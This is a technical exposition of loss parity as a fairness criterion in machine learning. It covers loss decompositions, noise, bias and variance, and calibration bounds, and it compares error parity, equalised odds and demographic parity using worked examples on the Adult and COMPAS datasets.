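*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) proves this formula for models that minimise a weighted sum of the group losses, though the algebra works for any model. It also explains that, when data are unlimited, the divergence arises because the best single model gives people with the same features a weighted average of the groups' true probabilities. Suppose men with certain features have a probability of 0.4, women with the same features have 0.2, and the two groups carry equal weight. The model outputs 0.3 for all of them, which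 adds 0.023 to the men's loss and 0.026 to the women's.

This divergence is zero if men and women with the same features have the same true probability, or if a person's sex can be determined from the features. Even then, the entropy terms can differ between the groups. Martinez and colleagues conclude that, in that case, making the losses exactly equal requires either a worse model or better features.

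They also measured group losses on the Adult dataset, without giving the models sex as a feature. Ordinary logistic regression had a cross-entropy of 0.204 for women and 0.411 for men. The gap ranged from 0.176 to 0.211 across the nine methods they compared, several of which were designed for fairness. The method with the narrowest gap had losses of 0.227 for women and 0.403 for men, so about three quarters of the narrowing relative to logistic regression came from worse predictions for women. However, changes this small are about the size of the variation between random splits of the data.

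### Base rates alone can create a gap

The entropy term is easiest to see in a model whose only input is sex. With the Adult base rates from Zhao and colleagues, it gives every man a probability of 0.310 and every woman 0.113. Those are the true rates, so the model is calibrated within groups and both divergence terms are zero. Its cross-entropy is still 0.619 for men and 0.353 for women, because the outcome is less uncertain at a rate of 0.113 than at 0.310.

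If nobody can improve the men's predictions, loss parity requires women's loss to rise to 0.619. Two different probabilities achieve this:

| Probability given to every woman | Women's cross-entropy | Predicted high earners per 1,000 women | Women's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.113 (true rate) | 0.353 | 113 | 0.113 |
| 0.449 | 0.619 | 449 | 0.113 |
| 0.0043 | 0.619 | 4 | 0.113 |

With a score of 0.449 for women, the model rates them as more likely than men to earn over $50,000, when they are about a third as likely. With a score of 0.0043, it gives them almost no chance of earning that much. A lender who relied on these scores would favour women in the first case and reject almost all of them in the second. Both scores satisfy loss parity equally well, but both are badly miscalibrated. Adding a penalty on the loss gap does not determine which score the model will use either. Women's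 loss is lowest at their true rate, so once the weight on their loss is negative, moving the score away from that rate in either direction improves the objective.

The model predicts a low income for everyone in all three rows, so its cross-entropy can be equal across groups while their error rates still differ by 20 points.

The average loss over everyone rises from 0.532 to 0.619, and all of the increase comes from higher loss for women. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves more generally that, for any non-negative loss, if two groups have equal losses, the overall loss is at least as high as the lowest loss any model can achieve on the harder group.

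### Noise, bias and variance

Real models learn from limited data, which adds another source of unequal losses. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, imagine training the same kind of model on many random samples, and they split each group's expected loss into three parts:

- **Noise** is the loss of the best possible prediction from the available features.
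- **Bias** is the loss of the model's typical prediction, measured against that best prediction. The typical prediction is the average over training samples for squared loss and the majority vote for zero-one loss.
- **Variance** is how far the predictions from individual training samples stray from the typical one.

Noise corresponds to the entropy term, and bias and variance together correspond to the divergence term. The theorem covers squared loss, zero-one loss, and false positive and false negative rates, but not cross-entropy.

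The loss gap is then

|(noise_0 − noise_1) + (bias_0 − bias_1) + (variance_0 − variance_1)|

Chen and colleagues prove that if groups differ in noise, a model can have an expected loss gap of zero only if it gets additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. This is because differences in bias and variance would have to cancel the difference in noise, and the best possible model has no bias or variance.

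A small gap in loss between groups is therefore weak evidence that a model is good. If noise alone causes a loss of 0.06 in one group and 0.13 in the other, a model that fits the second group as well as possible but underfits the first by 0.07 has a loss of 0.13 in both. Improving the model for the first group would then create a gap.

With squared loss, the noise term depends only on the data. With zero-one loss, it also depends on the model, because the formula multiplies the noise by a factor based on how often the model agrees with the best prediction. Chen and colleagues remark that noise cancels out when comparing the gaps of two models, but under their formula this holds exactly only for squared loss.

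The split is useful because each part has a different remedy. A more flexible model can reduce bias, more data can reduce variance and new variables can reduce noise. Than identifies much the same three sources of disparity but measures the ratio of the group losses instead of their difference, and the two measures can disagree. On the Adult dataset, moving from the model that uses only sex to Martinez and colleagues' logistic regression reduces the difference from 0.266 to 0.207 but raises the ratio from 1.75 to 2.01.

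Than also argues that limited data make disparity unavoidable even when a perfect model exists. The theorem behind this claim is weaker, showing only that for any learning method there are noise-free tasks on which the expected ratio of group losses is at least about 1/4. This bound does not exclude a ratio of 1, which would mean equal losses.

Reducing the loss that variance causes in the worse-off group does not always require more data from that group. In the linear models of *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025), both groups share one set of estimated coefficients, so new data from either group can help both. Estimation error hurts one group more only because the groups' features are distributed differently. The error from any one sample can benefit at most one group, compared with the model the developer was aiming for. When it does, the other group's weighted loss rises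 by more than the first group's falls, so a small change in the average loss can hide a larger shift between groups.

### How far more data and better features narrow gaps

Chen and colleagues tested their account on three prediction tasks. On the Adult dataset, they trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) without sex as a feature. The model was well calibrated for both sexes, but its squared loss was 0.13 for men and 0.06 for women.

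They then varied the amount of training data. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the difference in false negative rates by 40%. To see where this would end, they fitted a curve to each group's error, of the form

error = α n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The fitted curves put the remaining differences at about 0.04 for false negative rates and 0.08 for false positive rates. The forest trained on the full training set had differences of 0.06 and 0.078, so more data would still help somewhat with false negatives but hardly at all with false positives.

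To see whether noise could explain the rest, they estimated the lowest achievable error rate for each sex in three ways:

| Method | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.001 to 0.040 | 0.001 to 0.027 |
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 0.29 | at most 0.13 |

All three methods give higher noise estimates for men, which supports the view that men's incomes are harder to predict from these features. But the sizes of the estimates are unreliable, because the methods give incompatible results: the nearest-neighbour method estimates men's noise at 0.10 or more, and the Bhattacharyya method at 0.04 or less. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that noise estimates are not guaranteed to converge without further assumptions about the data.

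Noise is irreducible only for a given set of features. To find where new variables might help, Chen and colleagues looked for subgroups with unusually large differences in error rates between men and women. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, 12% of the sample, the forest missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that, among managers, the available features may explain more of the variation in men's pay than in women's. If so, finer job categories could help, but they did not have the data to test this.

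The second task was to predict deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, but the model's losses for them were very different, so base rates were not the main explanation. Group size did not fully explain the differences either, because white patients made up 71% of the sample but did not have the lowest loss. Some of the gaps between ethnic groups shrank with more data. Others were concentrated in particular illnesses, with error rates across ethnic groups ranging from 0.12 to 0.30 among cancer patients and from 0.05 to 0.20 among cardiac patients.

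In the third task, predicting book review ratings, the squared loss was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that enough additional reviews of books by the less represented sex could remove this gap. The gap would then come entirely from variance, and collecting more reviews would be a much better remedy than a gap penalty.

In preliminary tests, training a separate model for each group raised the error rates of both groups, because each model had less data and could not learn from the other group's data.

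### Equal feature noise, unequal losses

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that noise can cause a gap in loss between groups even when the data are equally good for everyone. In the paper's setting, a true quantity z, such as a student's knowledge, determines the outcome exactly and in the same way for both groups. There are unlimited data, but the model's only input is a noisy measurement of z, such as an exam score. The measurement error is random and has the same distribution for every person.

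With noisy measurements, the best linear prediction pulls everyone towards the population average, because an extreme score is partly luck. This costs most for people who are far from that average. In Khani and Liang's main example, the outcome equals z. The larger group, two thirds of the population, has an average z of 1 with a variance of 0.5, and the smaller group has an average of 4 with a variance of 1. The measurement error has a variance of 1. The expected squared losses work out as follows:

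| Model | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Same slope, separate intercepts | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Separate line for each group | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The single line pulls predictions towards the overall average of 2, which is closer to the larger group's average. It underestimates the smaller group by 0.55 on average and overestimates the larger group by 0.27.

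Telling the model which group a person belongs to lowers both groups' losses and narrows the gap, but two people with the same knowledge and the same exam score then get predictions 1.8 apart if they come from different groups. Fitting a separate line for each group still leaves a gap of 0.17, because the same measurement error leaves more uncertainty about members of a more varied group. This remaining gap is noise in Chen and colleagues' sense, although the data are equally good for both groups.

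Khani and Liang derive a formula for the single-line case. With one feature, the gap in squared loss is

| s² (difference in variances) − s² (difference in group shares) × (difference in means)² |

where s is the true slope times the fraction of the measured variance that is error, and each difference is taken in the same order. With more error, s grows and so does the gap. If the groups have equal variances and equal sizes, the gap is zero even when their means differ.

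Their experiments mostly fit the formula. They added equal random noise to every feature of several real datasets and fitted linear regressions. When they predicted crime rates in communities grouped by race, the gap in squared loss grew with the noise. When they predicted law students' grades, the gap between white and non-white students grew if the model was not given their race, but not if it was. The gap did not grow between male and female law students, or between boys and girls in a dataset of school grades, where the groups have similar sizes and variances. Leaving out features, which has nearly the same effect as adding very large noise, widened the gap in every comparison except the one between male and female law students.

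### Calibrated and equally accurate, but with different losses

The entropy term compares a person's outcome with everything the features could reveal. A second way to split the loss uses only the model's score. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) divides cross-entropy into calibration error and refinement error. Applied to one group, this gives

L_a = E[ D( P(Y = 1 | f(X), A = a) ‖ f(X) ) | A = a ] + H(Y | f(X), A = a)

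The divergence is now the calibration error, the mismatch between a score and the actual share of positives among group members with that score. The entropy is the refinement error, the uncertainty that remains when the score is known. It includes the uncertainty no model could remove and the loss from giving the same score to people whose true probabilities differ. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) gives the same split for proper losses in general. These are losses, such as cross-entropy and squared loss, for which the true probability is the best prediction.

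If a model is calibrated within groups, a group's cross-entropy equals the average entropy of its scores, so one can compute it without labels. Loss parity then requires the two groups' scores to be equally uncertain on average, which calibration does not ensure.

Adding equal accuracy does not bring it about either. Consider two calibrated groups:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Everyone at 0.9 | 80% at 1, 20% at 0.5 |
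| Base rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Error rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Squared loss | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.325 | 0.139 |

If a score of 0.5 counts as a yes, everyone in both groups gets a positive prediction, so demographic parity and equalised odds also hold. But group 0 has more than twice the cross-entropy of group 1. In group 1, the scores show which predictions are uncertain, so someone could examine those cases more closely. Group 0 has the same number of mistakes, but its scores don't show who is more likely to be misclassified.

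These two groups are the extremes. For a calibrated group with error rate e, the cross-entropy lies between 2e log 2 and h(e), or between 0.139 and 0.325 when e = 0.10. It is lowest when all the uncertainty falls on a few people with scores of 0.5, and highest when every prediction is equally uncertain. Both limits are old results in information theory, and *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) credits the upper one to Fano and the lower one to several authors, including Hellman and Raviv. Hu and Xing (2012), in *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications*, confirm that Fano's limit is exact and tighten the lower limit by accounting for how rare the less common label is.

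A developer could equalise the losses here without better features for group 0 by lowering the scores of 1 in group 1 to 0.79. Decisions and accuracy would stay the same, but the model would assign a probability of 0.79 to outcomes it had correctly predicted with certainty.

### What low excess loss guarantees

Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores without being asked to. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove a bound that explains this. Define the excess loss as the model's overall loss minus that of the best possible model that knows both the features and the group. For cross-entropy, it is the average of the groups' divergence terms. Define a group's calibration gap as the average distance between a member's score and the actual share of positives among group members with that score. Then

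calibration gap of group a ≤ 2 √( excess loss / (κ p_a) )

where p_a is the group's share of the population. The constant κ is 1 for squared loss and 2 for cross-entropy with natural logarithms. (The paper gives 2/log 2, which is right for base-2 logarithms.)

The guarantee is loose for realistic numbers. With an excess loss of 0.01, the scores of women in the Adult dataset could still be off by 25 percentage points on average, and those of a group with 5% of the population by 63 points. The square root is part of the reason, and no proof could remove it. Liu and colleagues construct cases where, with n training examples, the excess loss falls in proportion to 1/n but the calibration gap only in proportion to 1/√n. For any given n, the gap in these cases is larger for smaller groups.

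In practice, models are much better calibrated than the bound guarantees. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the Adult dataset and found them close to calibrated by sex and by race. Leaving sex and race out of the features made calibration only slightly worse. With more training data, a given score came closer to corresponding to the same outcome rate in each group, but average scores still differed between groups among people with the same true label. Ordinary training therefore produces nearly calibrated scores without equalising losses across groups.

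The bound is of little use for a model with a loss-gap penalty. Suppose group 0's entropy term, H_0, is lower than group 1's, H_1. Group 1's loss cannot fall below H_1, so if the gap is at most γ, group 0's divergence must be at least H_1 − H_0 − γ. The excess loss is then at least p_0 times that amount. In the model that uses only sex, exact parity (γ = 0) requires an excess loss of at least 0.087, and the bound would then allow women's scores to be off by 73 points on average.

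A calibrated model can still have a high excess loss. Liu and colleagues point out that a model predicting each group's average is perfectly calibrated, however poor its predictions are. A model can therefore raise women's loss either by giving them wrong probabilities or by ignoring information about them and moving their scores towards the average for all women, which keeps the scores calibrated. Finocchiaro shows that adding a penalty for miscalibration leaves the best decision for each person unchanged, so a developer could not rely on it to steer training towards these vaguer scores. The penalty rewards accurate probabilities, so it works against a gap penalty that rewards a higher loss for women.

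Making a group's calibrated scores less informative can also raise its loss only up to a limit, reached when everyone in the group is given the group's base rate. For women in Adult, that limit is a cross-entropy of 0.353. The lowest loss for men among the nine methods that Martinez and colleagues compared was 0.395. With predictions of that quality for men, exact loss parity and calibration by sex cannot both hold on Adult. Better features or models would first have to bring men's loss down to 0.353.

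## When equal loss agrees with demographic parity and equalised odds

A perfect predictor satisfies loss parity and equalised odds, but not demographic parity if base rates differ. If a model makes mistakes, the criteria it can satisfy together depend on the base rates and on the balance between false positives and false negatives.

### The criteria as loss gaps

Error parity, equalised odds and demographic parity all compare the zero-one losses of two groups. They differ in whose losses they include and in what they count as the right answer:

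| Criterion | People compared | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error parity | Everyone in each group | The true label |
| Equalised odds | Positives and negatives, separately | The true label |
| Equal opportunity | Positives only | The true label |
| Demographic parity | Everyone in each group | "Yes" for everyone |

If every label is positive, a group's error rate is the share of its members that the model rejects. Equal error rates then mean equal selection rates (the share of each group that gets a positive prediction), which is demographic parity. *M²FGB* (2025), a method for training boosted decision trees to minimise the worst group's loss, sets every label to positive to target demographic parity. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) also writes its fairness criteria as differences between group losses, so one set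 of proofs can bound how far each gap measured on a sample can be from the true gap.

The table is for zero-one loss. With cross-entropy, the last row compares the groups' averages of −log f(X), which can be equal even when the selection rates differ.

### What equalised odds implies for the loss gap

Write b_a for the base rate of group a. Like its error rate, the group's loss is a weighted average of its losses on positives, L_{a,1}, and on negatives, L_{a,0}:

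L_a = b_a L_{a,1} + (1 − b_a) L_{a,0}

Suppose the average loss among positives is the same in both groups, L_pos, and so is the average loss among negatives, L_neg. Subtracting one group's loss from the other's gives

L_0 − L_1 = (b_0 − b_1)(L_pos − L_neg)

For zero-one loss, L_pos is the false negative rate (FNR) and L_neg is the false positive rate (FPR). Equalised odds makes both rates the same across groups, so

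error gap = |b_0 − b_1| × |FPR − FNR|

Zhao and colleagues derived this identity. If base rates differ, a model that satisfies equalised odds also satisfies error parity exactly when its false positive and false negative rates are equal. For cross-entropy, the formula applies if the scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label, but equalised odds in the decisions is not enough.

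The formula also shows which group has the higher error rate. If the false negative rate is higher than the false positive rate, it is the group with the higher base rate, because a larger share of its members are actual positives. Models trained on Adult miss a large share of high earners and wrongly flag a much smaller share of low earners, so under equalised odds men would usually still have the higher error rate.

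*Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) claims a much stronger conflict, in which equalised odds and error parity can hold together only if base rates are equal or the model predicts at random. Its proof does not support this claim. The proof derives an exception when the true and false positive rates add up to 1, which means that the false positive and false negative rates are equal. A random model meets a different condition, that its true and false positive rates are equal. If a model's false positive and false negative rates are both 0.05 in each of two groups, it is right 95% of the time in both groups, whatever their base rates. The first parole model of Berk and colleagues also met both criteria with unequal base rates, because its false positive and false negative rates were both 0.40.

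The paper's own example also includes a detector that has equal accuracy across groups and nearly satisfies equalised odds. Out of 200 posts, 100 target group A and 20 target group B. A detector with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.30 for both groups has an accuracy of 0.75 for A and 0.71 for B. The alternative detector has an accuracy of 0.77 and a false positive rate of 0.23 for both groups, with true positive rates of 0.77 for A and 0.75 for B.

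The paper's experiments use the GAP penalty with its label weights and report balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Balanced accuracy does not depend on base rates, so it is equal across groups whenever equalised odds holds. The claimed conflict therefore does not apply to the quantity the paper measures.

Raising the decision threshold reduces false positives and adds false negatives, so a developer can usually find a threshold at which a group's false positive and false negative rates are equal. To satisfy equalised odds at that point, both groups must have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. If one group's labels are easier to predict, the developer can match the rates by randomising some of that group's decisions, but this is levelling down, because it makes that group's predictions worse without improving the other group's.

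### A worked example

Suppose group 0 has a base rate of 0.5 and group 1 has a base rate of 0.2, with 1,000 people in each. A positive label means someone would repay a loan, and a positive prediction means they get one. A model with a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both groups satisfies equalised odds. The last two columns show the results of changing only its decisions about group 1 to reach error parity.

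| | Group 0 | Group 1, equalised odds | Group 1, more false negatives | Group 1, more false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 350 | 140 | 80 | 140 |
| False negatives | 150 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| False positives | 50 | 80 | 80 | 140 |
| True negatives | 450 | 720 | 720 | 660 |
| False negative rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| Error rate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
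| Selection rate | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Under equalised odds, the error gap is 0.3 × |0.1 − 0.3| = 0.06. Raising group 1's false negative rate to 0.6 closes this gap, but 60 more people who would have repaid are denied loans, and nobody in group 0 benefits. The gap in false negative rates grows from 0 to 0.30, and the gap in selection rates grows from 0.18 to 0.24.

Adding false positives instead also closes the error gap and breaks equalised odds, but it narrows the gap in selection rates to 0.12. Either change satisfies error parity because refusing 60 people who would repay adds as many errors as lending to 60 who would not.

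A better model for group 0 could also bring error parity. If it identified 60 more of the people in group 0 who would repay, both groups would have an error rate of 0.14. But the false negative rates would be 0.18 and 0.30, and the gap in selection rates would again be 0.24. So whether the error gap closes through improvement or degradation does not determine what happens to the other criteria.

The developer can achieve both equalised odds and error parity here by moving the threshold for everyone. If the model's underlying scores follow bell curves of equal width for positives and negatives, and these curves are the same in both groups, the two error rates meet at about 0.18. Group 0's error rate then falls from 0.20 to 0.18, and group 1's rises from 0.14 to 0.18. The gap in selection rates rises only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.19.

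The groups' cross-entropy losses also still differ under equalised odds. If the original model gives a probability of 0.8 to everyone it accepts and 0.2 to everyone it rejects, the average cross-entropy is 0.639 among positives and 0.362 among negatives, a difference of 0.277. The group losses are 0.500 and 0.417, and the gap of 0.083 is the base-rate difference times 0.277.

### When equalised odds holds only approximately

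Zhao and colleagues also proved a bound for any classifier:

error gap ≤ |b_0 − b_1| × (FPR + FNR) + 2 × (equalised odds gap)

Here FPR and FNR are the rates in the whole population, and the equalised odds gap is the difference between the groups' true positive rates or between their false positive rates, whichever is larger. A model with few false positives, few false negatives and a small equalised odds gap therefore has a small error gap. But the bound can be very loose. In the example with extra false negatives, it allows an error gap of 0.75, while the actual gap is zero.

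Splitting the difference in group losses exactly is more informative. Write FNR_0 and FNR_1 for the groups' false negative rates, and likewise for the false positive rates. The difference between the error rates of groups 0 and 1 is the sum of

- (b_0 − b_1) × (average FNR − average FPR)
- (average base rate) × (FNR_0 − FNR_1)
- (1 − average base rate) × (FPR_0 − FPR_1)

where each average is the plain average of the two groups' values. Base rates create the first term, and unequal treatment of people with the same label creates the other two. With the extra false negatives, the terms are 0.105, −0.105 and 0. The model reaches error parity by treating creditworthy people in group 1 worse, by just enough to offset the effect of the base rates.

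This split also shows how far a model with error parity must be from equalised odds. Under error parity, the last two terms must cancel the first, and their weights add up to 1, so the equalised odds gap is at least |b_0 − b_1| × |average FNR − average FPR|. This lower bound is small if the base rates are similar or the average FNR is close to the average FPR.

### Demographic parity and the other criteria

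A model that satisfies equalised odds has a selection rate of b_a × TPR + (1 − b_a) × FPR in group a, where TPR is the true positive rate. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, subtract one group's rate from the other's to get

selection gap = |b_0 − b_1| × |TPR − FPR|

The gap is never larger than the base-rate difference, which Zhao and colleagues also proved. For models that do better than chance, the gap grows as they get better at separating positives from negatives, and for a perfect predictor it equals the base-rate difference. If base rates differ, demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold only if TPR = FPR, so the model must give positive predictions to actual positives and actual negatives at the same rate.

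In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) illustrate this with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers who apply would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. A model that preselects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the others in each group meets both criteria. But the preselected applicants in each group would repay at the same rate as the group as a whole, so the bank would do just as well choosing at random. Many legal and professional frameworks use demographic parity, partly because it needs no true labels. Bargh and colleagues recommend comparing the groups' base rates before relying on it.

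Demographic parity also limits how accurate a model can be for both groups. If 310 out of 1,000 men earn more than $50,000 and a model selects only 200 men, it must miss at least 110 high earners. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its selection rate and its base rate. Under demographic parity both groups have the same selection rate, which cannot be close to two very different base rates. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, use this argument to prove that

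error rate of group 0 + error rate of group 1 ≥ |b_0 − b_1|

On Adult, the right-hand side is 0.310 − 0.113 = 0.197, so the error rate for men or for women must be at least 0.098. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on Adult with no fairness constraint, and its error rates for men and women added up to 0.275, already above 0.197. The bound therefore does not prove that demographic parity would make that network less accurate. It also does not depend on group sizes, so the overall error rate can be low even if a small group has a high one.

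If demographic parity holds only approximately, the lower bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates falls by the size of the selection gap. The selection gap is therefore at least the base-rate difference minus the sum of the error rates. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and an error rate of 0.05 in each group, selection rates must differ by at least 0.20, whatever the training method.

Demographic parity and error parity are compatible, but if base rates differ, a model that satisfies both must make a different mix of errors in each group. In any group, false positives minus false negatives, as shares of the whole group, equals the selection rate minus the base rate. If both groups have the same selection rate and the same error rate, the group with the lower base rate must therefore have more false positives and fewer false negatives. Each difference equals half the difference in base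 rates. On the Adult dataset, that is about 98 more false positives and 98 fewer false negatives per 1,000 women than per 1,000 men.

In the loan example, the lowest error rate at which demographic parity and error parity both hold is 0.15. The model would lend to 350 people in each group. In group 0, its only mistakes would be refusing 150 people who would have repaid. In group 1, it would lend to everyone who would repay and to 150 people who would not. Both criteria can therefore hold exactly even when all the mistakes in one group are wrongful refusals and all the mistakes in the other are loans that will not be repaid.

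Zhao and Gordon also give conditions under which demographic parity brings error parity. They prove that the error gap is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the noise in both groups, meaning the error rate of the best possible decision rule for each group, added together
- the distance between the groups' feature distributions, meaning the largest difference in how often the two groups' features fall in any given set of values
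- the disagreement between the two groups' best rules, meaning the share of people for whom the rules give different decisions, in whichever group that share is smaller

A developer can reduce the distance by training a network to represent people without revealing their group. If the representations have the same distribution in both groups, any decision based on them satisfies demographic parity. Error parity then follows if the labels have little noise and the same rule is best for both groups.

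The theorem can guarantee a small error gap only if base rates are nearly equal. The three quantities in its bound do not depend on the classifier, so the bound must also hold for a classifier that rejects everyone. That classifier's error rate in each group is the group's base rate, so its error gap is the base-rate difference, and the sum of the three quantities can never be smaller than that. On Adult, the strongest version of this training cut the selection gap from 0.189 to 0.028, but the error gap only fell from 0.115 to 0.112.

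### Loss parity for each true label

Closing the per-label loss gaps completely requires equal losses among positives and equal losses among negatives:

L_{0,1} = L_{1,1} and L_{0,0} = L_{1,0}

With zero-one loss, equal loss across groups within each true label is equalised odds. *FairGrad* (2022) defines equalised odds this way, as an equal chance of a correct prediction for each true label. Khani and colleagues argue for separating the labels because refusing a loan to someone who would repay may do more harm than lending to someone who defaults. A penalty should therefore not push the losses of these two kinds of applicant towards each other. Overall loss parity does not separate the labels, so extra false negatives can make up for a lower base rate, as in the earlier example.

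For cross-entropy, equal average loss across groups for each label does not imply equalised odds. Suppose the model gives every positive in one group a probability of 0.6, and in the other group gives half the positives 0.9 and half 0.4. The average cross-entropy among positives is 0.511 in both groups, but with a threshold of 0.5 the true positive rates are 1 and 0.5. Equalised odds does not imply equal average cross-entropy for each label either, because different probabilities can lead to the same decisions.

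If people with the same label have the same score distribution in both groups, then the average loss for each label is equal across the groups for every loss function, and the decisions satisfy equalised odds at every shared threshold. The overall losses can still differ if the groups have different base rates. The gap equals the difference in base rates times the difference between the average loss on positives and the average loss on negatives.

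The choice of loss determines which feature of the scores the groups must share. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) sets out a general constraint in which the developer chooses the loss, with the zero-one and linear losses as special cases. If the linear loss is |Y − f(X)|, equal loss within each label means that positives have the same average score in both groups, and that negatives do too. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, call these conditions balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class.

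The cross-entropy version can still bring a model close to equalised odds in practice. On COMPAS, Khani and colleagues penalised the variance of group losses separately for each label:

| Model | Accuracy | Black–white gap in false positive rates | Black–white gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 66.8% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Moderate penalty | 66.1% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Strong penalty | 65.6% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

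An existing method that adjusts decisions after training reduced both gaps to 0.01, with an accuracy of 64.5%.

### Calibration and the compatible pairs

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration within groups conflicts with the two balance conditions unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate. Suppose positives have an average score of u in both groups and negatives have an average score of v. Then

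b_a = b_a u + (1 − b_a) v, or b_a (1 − u) = (1 − b_a) v

must hold for both groups. With two different base rates, the only solution is u = 1 and v = 0, so every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0. The result also holds approximately: a model that nearly meets all three conditions needs nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

The conflict concerns scores. Decisions based on calibrated scores can still satisfy equalised odds if the developer sets a separate threshold for each group and, where necessary, randomises some decisions. But two people with the same score, and so the same chance of a positive label, may then get different decisions because of their group.

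Calibration and demographic parity can hold together at some thresholds. Garg and colleagues give an example with 100 people in each of two groups and calibrated scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.75. The first group has 40, 20 and 40 people at these scores and the second has 40, 40 and 20, so their base rates are 0.56 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.49 satisfies demographic parity because it selects 60 people from each group, but a threshold of 0.55 selects 40 from the first and 20 from the second. The groups' average scores cannot be equal if their base rates differ, because calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate.

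Calibration is also compatible with loss parity, even when the groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose half of group 0 scores 0.8 and the other half 0.2, while everyone in group 1 scores 0.2. If the scores are calibrated, both groups have a cross-entropy of 0.500 and an error rate of 0.20. But with a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts half of group 0 and rejects everyone in group 1, including the fifth whose true label is positive.

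For groups with different base rates, the pairs compare as follows:

| Pair | Compatible? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Error parity and equalised odds | Yes | False positive and false negative rates are equal |
| Error parity and demographic parity | Yes | Each error rate is at least half the base-rate difference |
| Equalised odds and demographic parity | Only for a useless model | True and false positive rates are equal |
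| Calibration and equalised odds for scores | Only with perfect prediction | Every score is 0 or 1 and correct |
| Calibration and demographic parity | For decisions, not for average scores | The threshold gives equal selection rates |
| Calibration and equal cross-entropy | Yes | Scores are equally uncertain on average |

Error parity, equalised odds and demographic parity can hold at once only if the false positive, false negative and true positive rates are all 0.5, which makes the model no better than a coin toss.

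In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined which combinations of seven criteria can hold together. Each criterion equalises a single quantity across groups, and the seven include error parity, demographic parity and equal opportunity. They count a combination as possible only if every entry in the groups' tables of correct and incorrect predictions can still take a range of values, over a range of different base rates. By this standard every pair is possible, but no combination of four or more is. Equalised odds counts as two criteria because it equalises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

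## What equal loss costs each group

Whether a developer can close a loss gap without making any group worse off depends on the features and on whether the model may use group membership. In *Algorithm Design*, a paper in economic theory, Liang, Lu and Mu (2023) worked out when equal loss requires making a group worse off.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Each model has a pair of group losses (L_0, L_1), and the feasible set contains every pair that some model can achieve. The set is convex because a developer can choose randomly between two models for each prediction and, by varying the probabilities, achieve any pair on the line segment between theirs.

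Liang and colleagues say that one model dominates another if neither group's loss is higher, the gap between the two losses is no larger, and at least one of these three numbers is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates. Anyone who prefers lower losses and a smaller gap will choose a model on this frontier, whether they care most about the average loss, the worse-off group's loss or the gap.

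The shape of the frontier depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced, meaning that the best model for each group gives that group a lower loss than the other group. Inputs are likely to be balanced when a feature means different things in different groups. Liang and colleagues suggest that frequent changes of address may be a good sign for high-income borrowers, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign for low-income borrowers, who move because of evictions. Inputs are likely to be skewed towards one group when the features are more informative about that group, for example because hospitals keep better records on richer patients.

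With balanced inputs, narrowing the gap never requires raising both groups' losses. Suppose group 0's best model has losses of 0.10 for group 0 and 0.30 for group 1, while group 1's best model has losses of 0.25 and 0.15. Replacing group 0's best model with one whose losses are 0.28 and 0.32 would shrink the gap from 0.20 to 0.04, but both groups would be worse off. The developer could instead use group 1's best model for a randomly chosen 53% of predictions and group 0's best model for the rest. The losses would then be 0.18 and 0.22, so the gap would also be 0.04, but both groups would have lower losses than under the replacement.

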